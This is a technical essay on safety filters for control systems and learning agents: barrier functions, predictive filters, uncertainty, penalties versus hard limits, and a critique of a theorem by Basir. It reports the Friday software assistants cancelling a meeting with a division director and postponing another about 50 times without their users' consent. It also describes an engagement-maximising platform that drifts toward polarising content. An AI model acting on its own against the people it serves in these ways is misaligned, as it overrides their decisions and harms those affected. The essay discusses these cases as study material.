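Suppose a gust pushes the car just outside the safe set. If the set was the largest possible one, the car will hit the wall. But the set may be smaller than that, because an engineer assumed the brakes could slow the car at only 4 m/s² when they can manage 5. At 20 m/s the assumed safe distance is 50 metres, so a car 48 metres from the wall has h = −2. With γ = 0.5, the condition requires h to rise by at least one metre per second, which takes braking of 4.2 m/s². The car can do that, so it returns towards the safe set.

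Finding h is the hard part for complicated machines. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) constructs it from a safe set that somebody has already computed. The method, developed at Bosch, is for linear systems and convex sets, which have no dents or holes. It scales the set until its edge passes through the current state, and h is one minus the scaling factor. If the edge reaches the state at 80% of full size, h is 0.2. A parameter s between zero and one sets the largest fraction of h the system may lose per step, so with s = 0.1 the next value must be at least 0.18. In a test on an electric motor whose controller issues a new command every 150 microseconds, the filter's slowest calculation took 28 microseconds.

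### Keeping a plan in reserve

A *predictive safety filter* keeps a complete escape plan that it has already checked. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022) describe the basic version in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*. At every step, the filter looks for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that starts as close as possible to the main controller's command and leads to safety:

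minimise |u₀ − u_des|², subject to
- every predicted state is in the allowed set,
- every command is one the machine can carry out,
- the last predicted state is in a known safe set.

The machine carries out only u₀, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step. The final safe set can be very small; for a car, standing still in front of the wall is enough.

The safety filter in Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, stores its latest plan in case the search for a new one fails. It checks many random command sequences, starting from the state that the main controller's command would lead to. If at least one is safe, the filter lets the command through and stores the best sequence as the new plan. Otherwise it applies the next command of the old plan and adds one at the end to keep the vehicle stopped. The old plan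 still works because the vehicle has carried out only the plan's first command. Once the filter has found its first plan, it always has another, provided that the vehicle moves as the model predicts.

The plan has to be long enough for the car to stop. Stopping from 20 m/s takes four seconds, so a filter that plans only two seconds ahead would have to hold the car to 10 m/s, even on an empty road. Dropping the requirement that the plan end with the car at rest would remove this limit, but the filter would then be no better than any other check that covers only the next few moments.

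Random search can miss a safe plan, but in this design that only causes an unnecessary override. Park and colleagues limit how often this happens by testing many samples. If 1% of the sequences the filter might draw were safe, 500 independent draws would miss them all about 0.7% of the time. Their filter also spreads its samples over several separate groups, because a vehicle in front of an obstacle can often pass on the left or the right, but samples clustered around the average of the two go straight into it.

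A fixed list of commands is not enough when there are disturbances, as the cruise-control example showed. For linear systems with bounded disturbances, Leeman and colleagues include in the plan a rule for correcting deviations as they occur. The filter checks the whole tube of states the machine might pass through. Earlier versions fixed the correcting rule beforehand. Choosing it together with the plan gives a larger safe set and fewer overrides, but requires more computation at each step.

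Hobbs and colleagues note that the component proposing the plans can be a neural network, because the filter adopts a plan only after checking it. However, a filter that checks the plan only at certain moments can miss an obstacle between them. A car at 20 m/s moves two metres in a tenth of a second, so a check every tenth of a second could overlook an obstacle one metre thick. The same problem arises when engineers combine barrier functions with a backup manoeuvre, because the barrier condition must hold at every moment of the manoeuvre, and there are infinitely many moments. Cohen and colleagues work out when a set defined by infinitely many conditions is invariant and when a finite number of conditions is enough. In practice, engineers check more often or leave a margin.

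Wabersich and colleagues compare the main types of enforcement method for linear systems. In their account, checking whether a state is in a precomputed set takes little computation but leads to abrupt interventions. Barrier functions are easy to tune and can bring a system back from outside the set, but they are hard to construct when there are many constraints. Predictive filters can handle many constraints but must solve a larger problem at every step. Wabersich and colleagues also use the comparison to promote their own combination of the first two methods, but the trade-offs they describe match those in the other papers.

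### No command satisfies both rules

The barrier condition requires the car 60 metres from the wall to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If a lorry is close behind, a second filter might forbid braking harder than 2 m/s² so that the lorry does not run into the car. The car can then obey either rule alone, but not both.

The mistake was to compute the two safe sets separately instead of computing one for all the rules together. The states that belong to both sets do not necessarily form a safe set, because the command that keeps the car in one may take it out of the other. If the car may never brake harder than 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so braking with only 60 metres left is too late. With a single safe set, the filter treats 2 m/s² as the maximum braking and starts to slow the car in time.

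Enforcing all the rules in a single filter is often too expensive, or the rules come from different teams. Hobbs and colleagues describe both integrated and modular systems in aircraft. An integrated system called Auto ICAS handles collisions with the ground and with other aircraft together, so when it avoids another aircraft, it considers only manoeuvres that also miss the ground. It costs more and takes longer to develop than a modular system, which keeps the filters separate and deals with the most urgent danger first. A modular system might therefore pull up from the ground and cross into forbidden airspace. Its designers have decided in advance which rule the aircraft may break, so only the top-ranked rule can remain a strict guarantee.

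### The formula assumes stronger brakes

The function h = d − v²/(2b) already allows for how hard the car can brake. A common shortcut starts from the distance d alone. As the brakes do not appear in dd/dt, engineers apply the barrier condition twice, first to d and then to the quantity dd/dt + γd. For the car this gives

u ≤ γ²d − 2γv

With γ = 2 per second, the condition lets a car at 20 m/s hold its speed until it is 20 metres from the wall, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at about 14 m/s. At 15 metres and 20 m/s, the condition would require braking of 20 m/s², four times what the car can do. The condition guarantees safety only if the car's braking is unlimited.

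Capping the command at 5 m/s² ensures the car can carry it out, but does not restore the guarantee. The remedy is to build the real limit into the safe set, as the braking distance does, or to use a predictive filter, which plans only with commands the machine can carry out. The limit should be a cautious estimate, since brakes wear.

### Stuck at the wall

Suppose a small robot that can move in any direction has to reach a point behind a long wall, and its main controller always steers straight at that point. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall and leaves the sideways part, so the robot slides along until the target is directly across the wall. The sideways part is then zero and the robot stays there for good, even though every command was safe and as close as possible to the original. Control engineers call such a resting point an unwanted equilibrium.

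The obstacle's shape matters. A round pillar also has such a point, but a robot slightly to one side of that point slides around the pillar and continues to its target. At the long wall, a robot pushed sideways slides back to the same place.

A robot standing at the wall is safe, so a better barrier function would not help. One remedy is a route planner that first sends the robot to a point beyond the end of the wall. Another is to require arrival by a deadline. Borquez and colleagues do this with *liveness filters*, which change a command when the system would otherwise miss the deadline. In one of their simulations, a rocket has one second to reach a landing pad, and its original controller cannot guarantee that it will. A liveness filter can guarantee arrival only from states where the system can still reach the target in time, so it has to act before the robot has spent too long at the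 wall.

### Another quantity runs away

A filter can also keep its own constraint perfectly while something else in the system grows without limit. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three quantities, a position p, its speed q and a third quantity z:

dp/dt = q, dq/dt = u, dz/dt = az + 3p + q

The only rule is that p must not become negative. Without a filter, the controller brings all three quantities to fixed values, both for a = −1 and for a = 1. With a twice-applied barrier filter, using constants 2 and 3, the system still settles at the intended values for a = −1, but for a = 1, z grows without bound even though p stays non-negative.

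The filter keeps both p and 2p + q at zero or above, so their sum, 3p + q, is never negative. With a = 1, z therefore rises at a rate of at least z. If z starts at 1, it exceeds 22,000 after ten seconds. To bring z down, the controller would have to make 3p + q sufficiently negative for a while, but the filter overrides every command that would do so. The filter intervenes even when the original controller would have kept p non-negative, because p would be falling faster than the barrier condition allows.

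Control theorists call a system *minimum phase* if the remaining quantities settle by themselves while a controller holds the regulated quantity at its target. Choi and colleagues adapt this idea to filters, which can push the remaining quantities in only one direction. For linear systems with a single input, they show that their condition holds only if the remaining part is stable without help. In the example this means a < 0, and for a = 1 they conclude that the designer must not use the filter. Similarly, an office that has to decide every application within 30 days could meet the limit every month by deciding hastily, while the backlog of appeals kept growing.

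If a second input acts directly on z, the filter can include an extra condition that makes z decay. In their simulation, the whole system then settles. In some nonlinear systems, one input is enough. Choi and colleagues simulate a cart that balances a pole, with a filter that keeps the pole within 60 degrees of upright. With a plain filter, the pole stays within the limit but the cart drifts away. A control law that is also designed to steady the cart keeps everything bounded when γ is 10, but the cart still drifts when γ is 2. The smaller γ is the more conservative setting for the pole, but it makes the pole respond too slowly to steady the cart.

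A more general remedy is to add a limit on z to the allowed set and recompute the safe set, so that the filter acts while z can still be kept within its limit. This works only if the designers know that z exists and have included it in the state.

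## What changes when the system learns?

A safety filter works with any main controller, including one that learns, but it relies on a model of the car and the road. If the brakes are weaker than in the model, the filter can pass a command that leads to a crash, whether or not the controller learns. Safety is therefore much easier to enforce when the controller learns but the car's physics are known and fixed than when the physics are unknown or changing.

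### Learning by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. It adjusts its *policy*, the rule that chooses an action in each state, to collect more reward. Early policies are close to random and can be unsafe. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated emergency-braking task. The set of states that the current policy can keep safe is small at first and grows during training. A policy trained for 50 steps eventually breaks the safety constraint, while one trained for 10,000 steps keeps it.

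A program can crash a simulated car thousands of times while it learns, but a real car needs a filter from the start. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce the performance the program finally reaches. Many researchers had expected the filter to make the finished policy worse, since the program cannot try everything. Earlier studies had also found that a policy designed without regard to the filter may set off rapid switching.

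### The filtered decision process

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The program tries to maximise its *return*, the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by ρᵗ, where the discount factor ρ is below one. Oh and colleagues add a forbidden region and require the probability of ever entering it to be zero. They define an action as safe if every next state it could lead to lies in the largest safe set.

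Their filter, written φ, meets two conditions in every state s of the largest safe set:

- whatever action a the program proposes, φ(s, a) is a safe action;
- if a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

They call such a filter *perfect*, or least restrictive, because it never overrides a safe action.

The filter then becomes part of the program's surroundings. In this *filtered decision process*, the program may propose any action, but the next state and the reward come from the action the filter lets through. For the program, this is an ordinary decision process with no dangerous actions.

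Oh and colleagues prove three things about it:

- Every trajectory stays in the largest safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- A policy whose return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place when the policy is used.

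### Why nothing is lost in the long run

Suppose the car can accelerate, coast or brake fully, and full braking slows it at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s and 40 metres from the wall, only full braking is safe. Whichever action the program proposes, the filter outputs full braking, so all three proposals lead to the same next state and reward. At 100 metres, all three actions are safe and the filter changes none of them. In both places, the program can bring about exactly the outcomes available to a perfectly careful driver.

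The proof applies this reasoning to every state at once. Let J(s) be the best return obtainable from state s. In the filtered process it satisfies

J(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + ρ E[J(s′)] }

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state after the filtered action. For a driver restricted to safe actions, the equation is

J(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + ρ E[J(s′)] }

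As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so the two equations are the same. Because ρ is less than one, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return is the same in both problems.

An existing convergence proof applies unchanged to the filtered process because that process has fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. The proof's other conditions, such as enough exploration, must still hold. The theorem does not guarantee convergence for an algorithm that would not converge without a filter.

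Training does not reward the program for caution, because at 40 metres it receives the same reward for proposing full acceleration as for proposing full braking. The finished policy may well propose acceleration, so only the combination of policy and filter is safe. If someone later removes the filter because the system has driven for years without an accident, the policy alone may drive into the wall.

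### What the theorem assumes

The largest safe set must not be empty, and every training run must start inside it. Oh and colleagues prove that from any state outside it, every fixed policy has some chance of ending in the forbidden region. Requiring every possible next state to be safe also restricts the disturbances. If gusts of wind follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, then wherever the car is, there is a tiny chance of a gust strong enough to push it into the wall. No state is then safe in this strict sense, so somebody has to set a maximum gust strength.

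The filter must be perfect, which is a strong assumption because grid methods can handle only a few state variables. If the filter also overrides some safe actions, the same proof shows only that the program reaches the best return this stricter filter permits. For example, a car rewarded for quickly reaching a point near the wall would lose time by braking too early.

The comparison is also with the best safe policy, which may collect less reward than an unsafe one. The theorem concerns the return after training has converged, so it does not cover how long training takes.

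The dynamics, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. Under this assumption, engineers can compute one filter and use it for any number of policies. They need a new filter if the forbidden region moves or if the same action begins to have different effects.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks, using a small car with two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward by driving fast along a circle inside such a wall. The program receives 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a grid.

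They therefore trained a fallback policy and an approximate safety value by reinforcement learning, and built two filters from them. One overrides the program when the learned value is too low. The other is a simulating switch like the one on the F-16. Its fallback policy has up to 100 steps to bring the car nearly to a stop without an accident.

They compared these filters with two methods that have none. *Constrained policy optimization* allows expected violations up to a set limit. With *soft actor-critic*, a violation ends the run, so the program gets no later rewards. The filtered programs also used soft actor-critic. They ran each method with five random seeds and made the main comparison after 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

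The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task with any seed. The learned-value filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. In Goal, both filtered programs reached about the same return as soft actor-critic, and constrained policy optimization caught up only after much longer training. In Circle, the program with the simulating filter learned fastest and finished with a clearly higher return than the others. This is plausibly because driving fast near a wall often leads to crashes, and preventing them leaves more training time for useful driving. In Goal, where the direct route is often free of obstacles, the filter did not speed up learning as much.

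These results support the claim that a filter does not have to reduce performance, but some of the conditions were favourable. The count of zero covers only the training of the driving policy. The fallback policy had already trained for two million simulated steps, 20 times as many as the comparison in Goal. The simulating filter also had an exact model, because the car drove in the simulator itself. For the other filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations, so the results may somewhat overstate its performance.

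### A wet road

Suppose the filter assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the real limit is 2.5 m/s². At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 40 metres and counts the car as safe with 20 metres to spare. The real stopping distance is 80 metres. Even if the car brakes fully at once, it reaches the wall at

√(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 60) = 10 m/s

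A switch that waits until the car is 40 metres away does worse, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

A human driver using this filter would crash too, but the error is more dangerous with a learning controller. The program isn't penalized for proposing unsafe actions, so if it is rewarded for speed, it will probably learn to drive right up to the boundary and rely on the filter to brake. A cautious driver might never get close enough to the boundary for its position to matter.

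### Planning for the worst value

If the engineers know that the braking limit lies between 2 and 6 m/s², they can compute the safe set for 2. The car then needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the filter begins to brake in time on the wet road as well. For a barrier function h, the general rule is that the chosen command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh for every θ in Θ

where θ stands for the unknown quantities and Θ for the range of values they might have. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, allow for uncertainty both in how the system moves by itself and in how strongly the controls act on it. The wet road is an example of the latter.

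This guarantee is certain as long as the true value lies in the range. But on a dry road with a limit of 5 m/s², the filter keeps the car 60 metres further back than necessary. If the range is very wide, there may be no safe states left.

### Narrowing the range with data

Measurements can recover some of the lost room. Suppose the car brakes as hard as it can and a sensor with an error of at most 0.2 m/s² reads 2.5 m/s². The braking limit must be between 2.3 and 2.7 m/s², so the filter can discard all other values. Control engineers call this *set-membership identification*. *Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) contrasts it with classical adaptive control, which keeps a single best estimate instead of a set of possible values.

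| What the engineers know | Possible limits | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original range | 2 to 6 m/s² | 100 m |
| A hard stop measured 2.5 m/s² | 2.3 to 2.7 m/s² | 87 m |
| A hard stop measured 5 m/s² | 4.8 to 5.2 m/s² | 42 m |

The guarantee stays certain while the car learns. A state that is safe for every value in the old range is also safe for every value in the smaller range left after a measurement, so measurements can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it. This holds only if the sensor's error stays within its stated limit and the braking limit stays constant.

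Engineers took some time to arrive at this combination. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) applied ideas from adaptive control, in which a controller corrects its estimates as it runs. Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Modular Adaptive Safety-Critical Control*, call that method conservative because it preserved every level of h, not only the safe set. Roughly, a car with 20 metres to spare could not use any of them. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) instead starts with a tightened safe set and widens it as set-membership identification reduces the model's error.

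A car learns about its brakes only by using them, and gentle braking feels the same on wet and dry roads because the tyres slip only when the brakes demand more grip than the road offers. Adaptive control uses the term *persistent excitation* for the requirement that a system keep moving in ways that reveal the unknown quantities. If a car needs 80 metres to stop but first brakes hard 60 metres from the wall, it learns this too late. To be sure of stopping on any road in the original range, it must test its brakes while it is still at least 100 metres away.

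### A buffer that follows the error

*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) describes a controller that does not need excitation. The controller runs an idealised simulation of the machine alongside the real one and makes the machine follow this copy. It can measure the difference between the two even without knowing the unknown quantities. From this difference and a limit on how steeply h changes, it calculates how far the machine's h could fall below the copy's. It then keeps the copy at least that far inside the safe set.

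Fisher and colleagues prove that the machine never leaves the safe set if the unknown quantities lie in a known range and the system starts with enough margin. As the machine follows the copy more closely, the buffer shrinks to zero, so the machine can eventually use almost the whole safe set. The estimates of the unknown quantities do not have to become correct. A second version of the method covers machines whose controls are of unknown strength.

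This guarantee holds with certainty, but it would not save the car on the wet road, because neither version limits how strong the control may be. While the car drives at a steady speed, it matches its copy and the buffer is zero. The difference appears only when the car brakes, and correcting it then takes more force than the tyres can transmit. When braking force is limited, the controller needs a margin before there is any error to measure.

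### Without a known range

Cohen and Belta do without a known range. Their method works with any estimation algorithm whose error stays bounded, and engineers do not need to know the bound. In return, it guarantees only that the system stays in an enlarged version of the safe set, and the enlargement grows with the largest estimation error δ. For the settings of their main simulation, the guaranteed condition works out as

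h ≥ −δ²/2

instead of h ≥ 0.

In that simulation, a robot with two unknown drag coefficients must drive around a round obstacle of radius 0.5. The function h is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus 0.25, so its minimum is −0.25, at the centre. Once δ exceeds about 0.7, the enlarged set therefore contains the whole obstacle, and the theorem no longer rules out a collision. The true coefficients were 0.8 and 1.4, and the robot's initial guesses were random numbers between 0 and 3, so δ could be as large as 2.7.

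All 100 runs, 25 for each of four estimation algorithms, were still free of collisions, though the theorem did not guarantee this for many of them. When Cohen and Belta increased the initial error, robots with a slow estimator hit the obstacle, while those with a fast one still avoided it. Cohen and Belta leave open how the speed of estimation relates to safety. A more cautious setting would shrink the enlargement, but it may demand more force than the robot's motors can supply. If engineers know a limit on the error, they can add a matching margin to h.

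### Statistical confidence bounds

Often the range can only be estimated from data. Suppose many hard stops gave an average limit of 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two standard deviations below the average is 4.4 m/s², which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 45 metres from 20 m/s. If the limits follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of stops will have a limit below 4.4 m/s². Planning for the worst value in an estimated range does not make the result certain, because the range may be wrong.

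*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the method with a simulated car that has to learn the shape of hilly ground from noisy measurements. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that supplies an error bar with each prediction. The car must not exceed a speed of 0.6. When the controller ignores the error bars, the car breaks the limit. When the controller plans to stay two standard deviations below the limit, the violations largely stop, but the car performs its task less well. Adding measurements from a stretch of ground that the earlier data had missed improves performance again, and the same margin then prevents all violations.

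Small probabilities of failure add up, which matters particularly for a region that must never be entered. If a car has a 99.9% chance of completing each trip safely and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 trips is about 63%. Controllers that limit the probability of a violation usually do so only over a finite planning period, which is much weaker than guaranteeing safety forever.

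The probabilities also depend on assumptions that may be wrong without the data showing it. Schoellig and colleagues fit several models to measurements of the hilly ground that had a gap in them. A model with the right kind of repeating pattern predicts the ground in the gap well, and a carefully tuned Gaussian process shows wide error bars there. Models with unsuitable assumptions give wrong predictions with narrow error bars. The same would happen with the car if all its hard stops had been on dry roads. The wet road's limit of 2.5 m/s² is more than eight standard deviations below the average, so the model would give it a probability close to zero.

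### What engineers do in practice

The review by Schoellig and colleagues covers ten years of work, mostly on systems that learn from recorded data before they are put to use, and discusses learning during operation only briefly. It also describes the guarantees each family of methods can offer. Gaussian processes mainly lead to probabilistic guarantees, and to worst-case ones only if their confidence regions are correct. Model-free reinforcement learning has no safety guarantee of its own, so any guarantee must come from an added component, such as a filter.

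Even the probabilistic guarantees are hard to obtain in full. Reliable confidence regions are often difficult to find, and those found tend to be too cautious to be useful. Safe sets that allow for the remaining uncertainty are also hard to construct. Engineers therefore often check random samples, keep a backup controller ready, or penalize temporary constraint violations instead of forbidding them. These choices are sensible, but they do not prove that a region is unreachable.

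Learning during operation also creates practical problems. A basic Gaussian process needs about eight times as much computation when the amount of data doubles, so updating it at every step may be too slow. With *event-triggered learning*, the system instead updates its model only when the predictions become too inaccurate. *Dual control* gives the controller a reason to choose informative actions, such as testing the brakes, alongside its main task.

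### When the dynamics keep changing

When a system narrows a range, its guarantees are certain only if the unknown quantity stays the same. Suppose the car measures a limit of 5 m/s² on a dry road, narrows the range to between 4.8 and 5.2, and then drives into rain. The true limit is now 2.5, which is outside the range, and the filter is as wrong as it was in the original example. The next hard stop will reveal the mistake, but by then the car may be only 42 metres from the wall. Event-triggered learning has the same weakness when the emergency stop is what triggers it.

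If the limit can change only slowly, the engineers can widen the range again after each measurement, at the fastest rate the limit could change. This works for brakes, which wear over months, so an occasional test is enough. But a wet patch can lower the limit within a metre, so the range has to keep its full width, and old measurements do not shorten the distance that the car must keep.

Estimators that give less weight to old data track such changes better. Cohen and Belta simulate two of them, but with true coefficients that stay constant. These estimators can still be wrong just after a change, when the filter may have to act.

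The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers a program that rewrites its own policy without limit. Basir also counts a change in the effects of the program's actions as adaptation, which the theorem does not cover. For example, people may respond differently to the same decision because they have learned how the system works.

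## How does a hard boundary differ from a preference?

A hard boundary needs a model, a safe set and a filter. A preference is simpler: designers set a penalty for hitting the wall, and the program weighs it against its other goals. Basir argues that a penalty cannot ensure responsibility, because it changes what the system prefers but still allows it to reach the bad states. Whether he is right depends partly on how the program weighs the penalty, and designers can choose from several methods.

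### Penalties

A penalty is a number that the designer subtracts from the reward each time the system enters a forbidden state. If the penalty is 20, a system that maximises its total reward will give up a gain of 10 to avoid the state, but will enter it for a gain of 30.

The program weighs the penalty by its probability, so an unlikely failure has little effect on its choice. If an action has a 1% chance of ending in the forbidden region, a penalty of 20 counts as 0.2, and the program will take that risk for any larger gain. Delay also shrinks the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 20 that arrives after 100 steps counts as about 7.3, so an immediate gain of 10 outweighs it.

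In a fully predictable machine, a large enough penalty can work as well as a hard limit. Suppose a car has a top speed of 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², and its program chooses an action ten times a second. The program receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.99, so its total future reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the car leaves the largest safe set, it hits the wall within about four seconds, or 40 steps. Discounting over 40 steps reduces a penalty to about 67% of its size, so a penalty of 160 for hitting the wall counts as at least 107 when the car leaves the set. Leaving therefore has a negative total value, while staying inside has a value of at least zero, so the best policy never leaves the safe set.

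This result fails when outcomes depend on chance. If a gust at some spot has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the car into the wall, a penalty of 160 becomes an expected penalty of less than 0.0002, and the program will drive through that spot for almost any gain. A larger penalty lowers the risk that the program accepts, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

### Budgets and strict priority

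Choosing a penalty means deciding how much reward would offset a crash, which is awkward. Many researchers in reinforcement learning avoid this by capping the expected harm from failures and having the program maximise its return within that cap. Some algorithms then adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the harm exceeds the cap and lowering it when the harm falls below.

A budget of 0.1 failures per run permits an average of one failure in ten runs. If failing increases its reward, the program has no reason to fail less often than that. The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. A policy that fails 100 times in one run out of 1,000, and never in the others, meets the same budget. Researchers have tried capping the expected cost at every step, or limiting the average cost of the worst runs. Oh and colleagues object that all these methods limit some statistic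 of the failures but still permit failures in individual runs. They describe their hard constraint as the limiting case in which the budget is zero or the cost assigned to a failure is infinite.

With *strict priority*, which philosophers call lexical priority, the program compares its options on safety first and uses reward only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. No reward can then make up for a higher risk. Taken literally, the program would give up any amount of reward to reduce a risk from 1% to 0.9999%.

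The four rules can be compared on a program that must choose one of three options and use it in every run. Option A earns nothing and never fails, option B earns 6 and fails 8% of the time, and option C earns 12 and fails 25% of the time.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | Choice without A |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | C | C |
| Budget of 0.1 failures per run | B | B |
| Strict priority for the lower risk | A | B |
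| Hard constraint | A | none |

With the penalty, C is worth 12 − 5 = 7 and B is worth 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. Strict priority and the hard constraint agree as long as a safe option exists. If no option is safe, strict priority still selects one, but the hard constraint rules out every option, as it does when the largest safe set is empty.

### Office assistants with forbidden states

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an early system that combined penalties with prohibitions. In the second half of 2000, about ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California each had a software assistant called Friday. It rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. The hard part was deciding when a Friday should act by itself and when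 it should ask its user, who might not answer in time.

The first version learned rules from its user's earlier answers. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The designers replaced the rules with a Markov decision process that gave a large penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting and smaller penalties for delays and for keeping colleagues waiting. According to Scerri and colleagues, the serious mistakes never recurred, so penalties worked well here.

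The 50 postponements are a small example of the problem that concerns Basir most, in which each step is harmless but the steps add up. He argues that reward-based models tend to hide this accumulation, although he grants that designers can add a memory to the state. Here the reward-based planner solved the problem because it added up the penalties for a whole sequence of delays, and one long delay had a lower total.

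Users still wanted firm guarantees about some things. On a simple form they could forbid a state, or an action in a particular state. Some forbade their Fridays from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others insisted that the assistant ask them in situations where they knew they would be available. Scerri and colleagues define a forbidden state s_f by the condition

Pr(the system ever reaches s_f from its starting state, under policy P) = 0

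Users could also require the system to reach a state, so the probability of reaching it must be one. This requirement is a liveness property, such as requiring a car to eventually arrive somewhere.

The planning algorithm works backwards from the forbidden states, ruling out every action that might lead to one. If this leaves a state with no permitted actions, that state becomes forbidden too, and the process repeats. The states that remain form the largest safe set of the assistant's model. When choosing among the available policies, the algorithm gives strict priority to avoiding forbidden states, then to meeting the users' requirements, and then to expected reward.

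When every policy risks a forbidden state, Friday still acts, but the algorithm records only whether a violation is possible, not how likely it is, so a 1% risk and a 99% risk count the same. The guarantee also covers only what the model includes. If a colleague moves the meeting to noon by phone, it is at lunchtime even though Friday has followed its rule.

### Basir's Theorem 2

Theorem 2 in Basir's 2026 paper is about a state x† that lies outside the admissible region but is "reachable under the system's execution semantics", meaning that the rules by which the system runs allow it to get there. The theorem states that no objective or after-the-fact governance can guarantee that the system will never enter x† in sustained autonomous operation.

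His proof sketch has two parts. The first is that objectives change which trajectories a system prefers but not which ones exist. While a path to x† exists, a system that explores, or that works with delayed or imperfect rewards, has a nonzero probability of taking it. The second is that governance after the event comes too late, because the system has already entered x†. This second part is true by definition, since a regulator who acts only after violations cannot prevent the first violation.

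The first part depends on what "reachable" means. If it means that some sequence of possible actions leads to x†, the theorem is false, and the car with the penalty of 160 is a counterexample. A driver could steer it into the wall, but the best policy never does. A policy that never takes a path to x† removes x† from the closed-loop reachable set, which contains the states the car can reach under that policy. Similarly, the Fridays could have moved a meeting to noon, but their policies kept lunchtimes free by giving that action a probability of zero.

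If "reachable" instead means reachable under the actual policy, the theorem is little more than the claim that a system that can enter a state has no guarantee against entering it. Objectives then do affect what is reachable, because they affect the policy, so the first step of the proof fails.

Basir's remedy is to restrict which states the system can reach. A safety filter does this by blocking certain commands. From the outside, the result looks the same as a policy that never issues them, but a penalty's guarantee holds only if the program has found the best policy and nobody has changed the other rewards. If somebody doubles the reward for driving fast, future rewards may be worth up to 200, and a penalty that counts as 107 may no longer be enough. The filter's guarantee depends on the model and the safe set, and holds even while the program is still learning.

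This supports a weaker theorem than Basir's. An objective alone gives no guarantee if the system keeps trying random actions, if it may learn imperfectly, or if its rewards may be wrong. Basir's theorem does not hold as stated, but the practical advice still does, because most learning systems meet at least one of these conditions.

### Does a system always find the path?

Basir also makes the stronger claim that sustained operation "will eventually discover a path" to any reachable inadmissible state. He calls this a structural property, not a matter of chance. In support, he notes that the set of states reachable within t steps never shrinks as t increases. But this is true of every system, because whatever is reachable within ten steps is also reachable within eleven. This doesn't imply that the set keeps growing or that the system will visit every state in it.

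If chance leads the system into the bad state, the answer depends on how the risk develops. Let p_t be the probability of entering at step t, given that the system has not entered before. The probability of staying out for n steps is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

If the risk of entering the forbidden region is a constant 10⁻⁴ per step, the probability of staying out for 10⁵ independent steps is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, so entry is nearly certain, as Basir says. But if the risk starts at 0.01 and halves at every step, the risks add up to 0.02, so the chance of ever entering is at most 2%, even if the system runs forever.

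Some cases fall in between. If the risk at step t is 0.01/t, the sum of the risks grows without limit, so the system is certain to enter the state eventually. However, the chance that it has done so is still only about 11% after 100,000 steps, and reaching 50% takes roughly 10³⁰ steps, which is longer than any system will run.

A program that chooses random actions at a fixed rate resembles the first case. If it must make three particular mistakes in a row to reach the bad state, and it makes each with a probability of 1%, then each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting there, and the program will probably do so within several million attempts. Designers often reduce this random exploration during training and switch it off when they deploy the system. The risk per attempt may then fall quickly enough to keep the total risk small, or it may disappear altogether.

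A system can also reach the bad state without randomness, because its objective leads there. Basir's example is a content platform that generates and ranks posts to increase engagement, and trains on people's responses to what it shows them. In time, polarising posts dominate and the volume of content overwhelms the human moderators. If this state has the highest engagement, better optimisation makes it more likely, so the risk rises over time. The objective in this example omits the harm or gives it too little weight, and a better objective might avoid the outcome. But designers seldom know in advance how much weight to give a social harm, which is a stronger reason for hard limits than the claim that a system will find every path left open to it.

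### When "never" is out of reach

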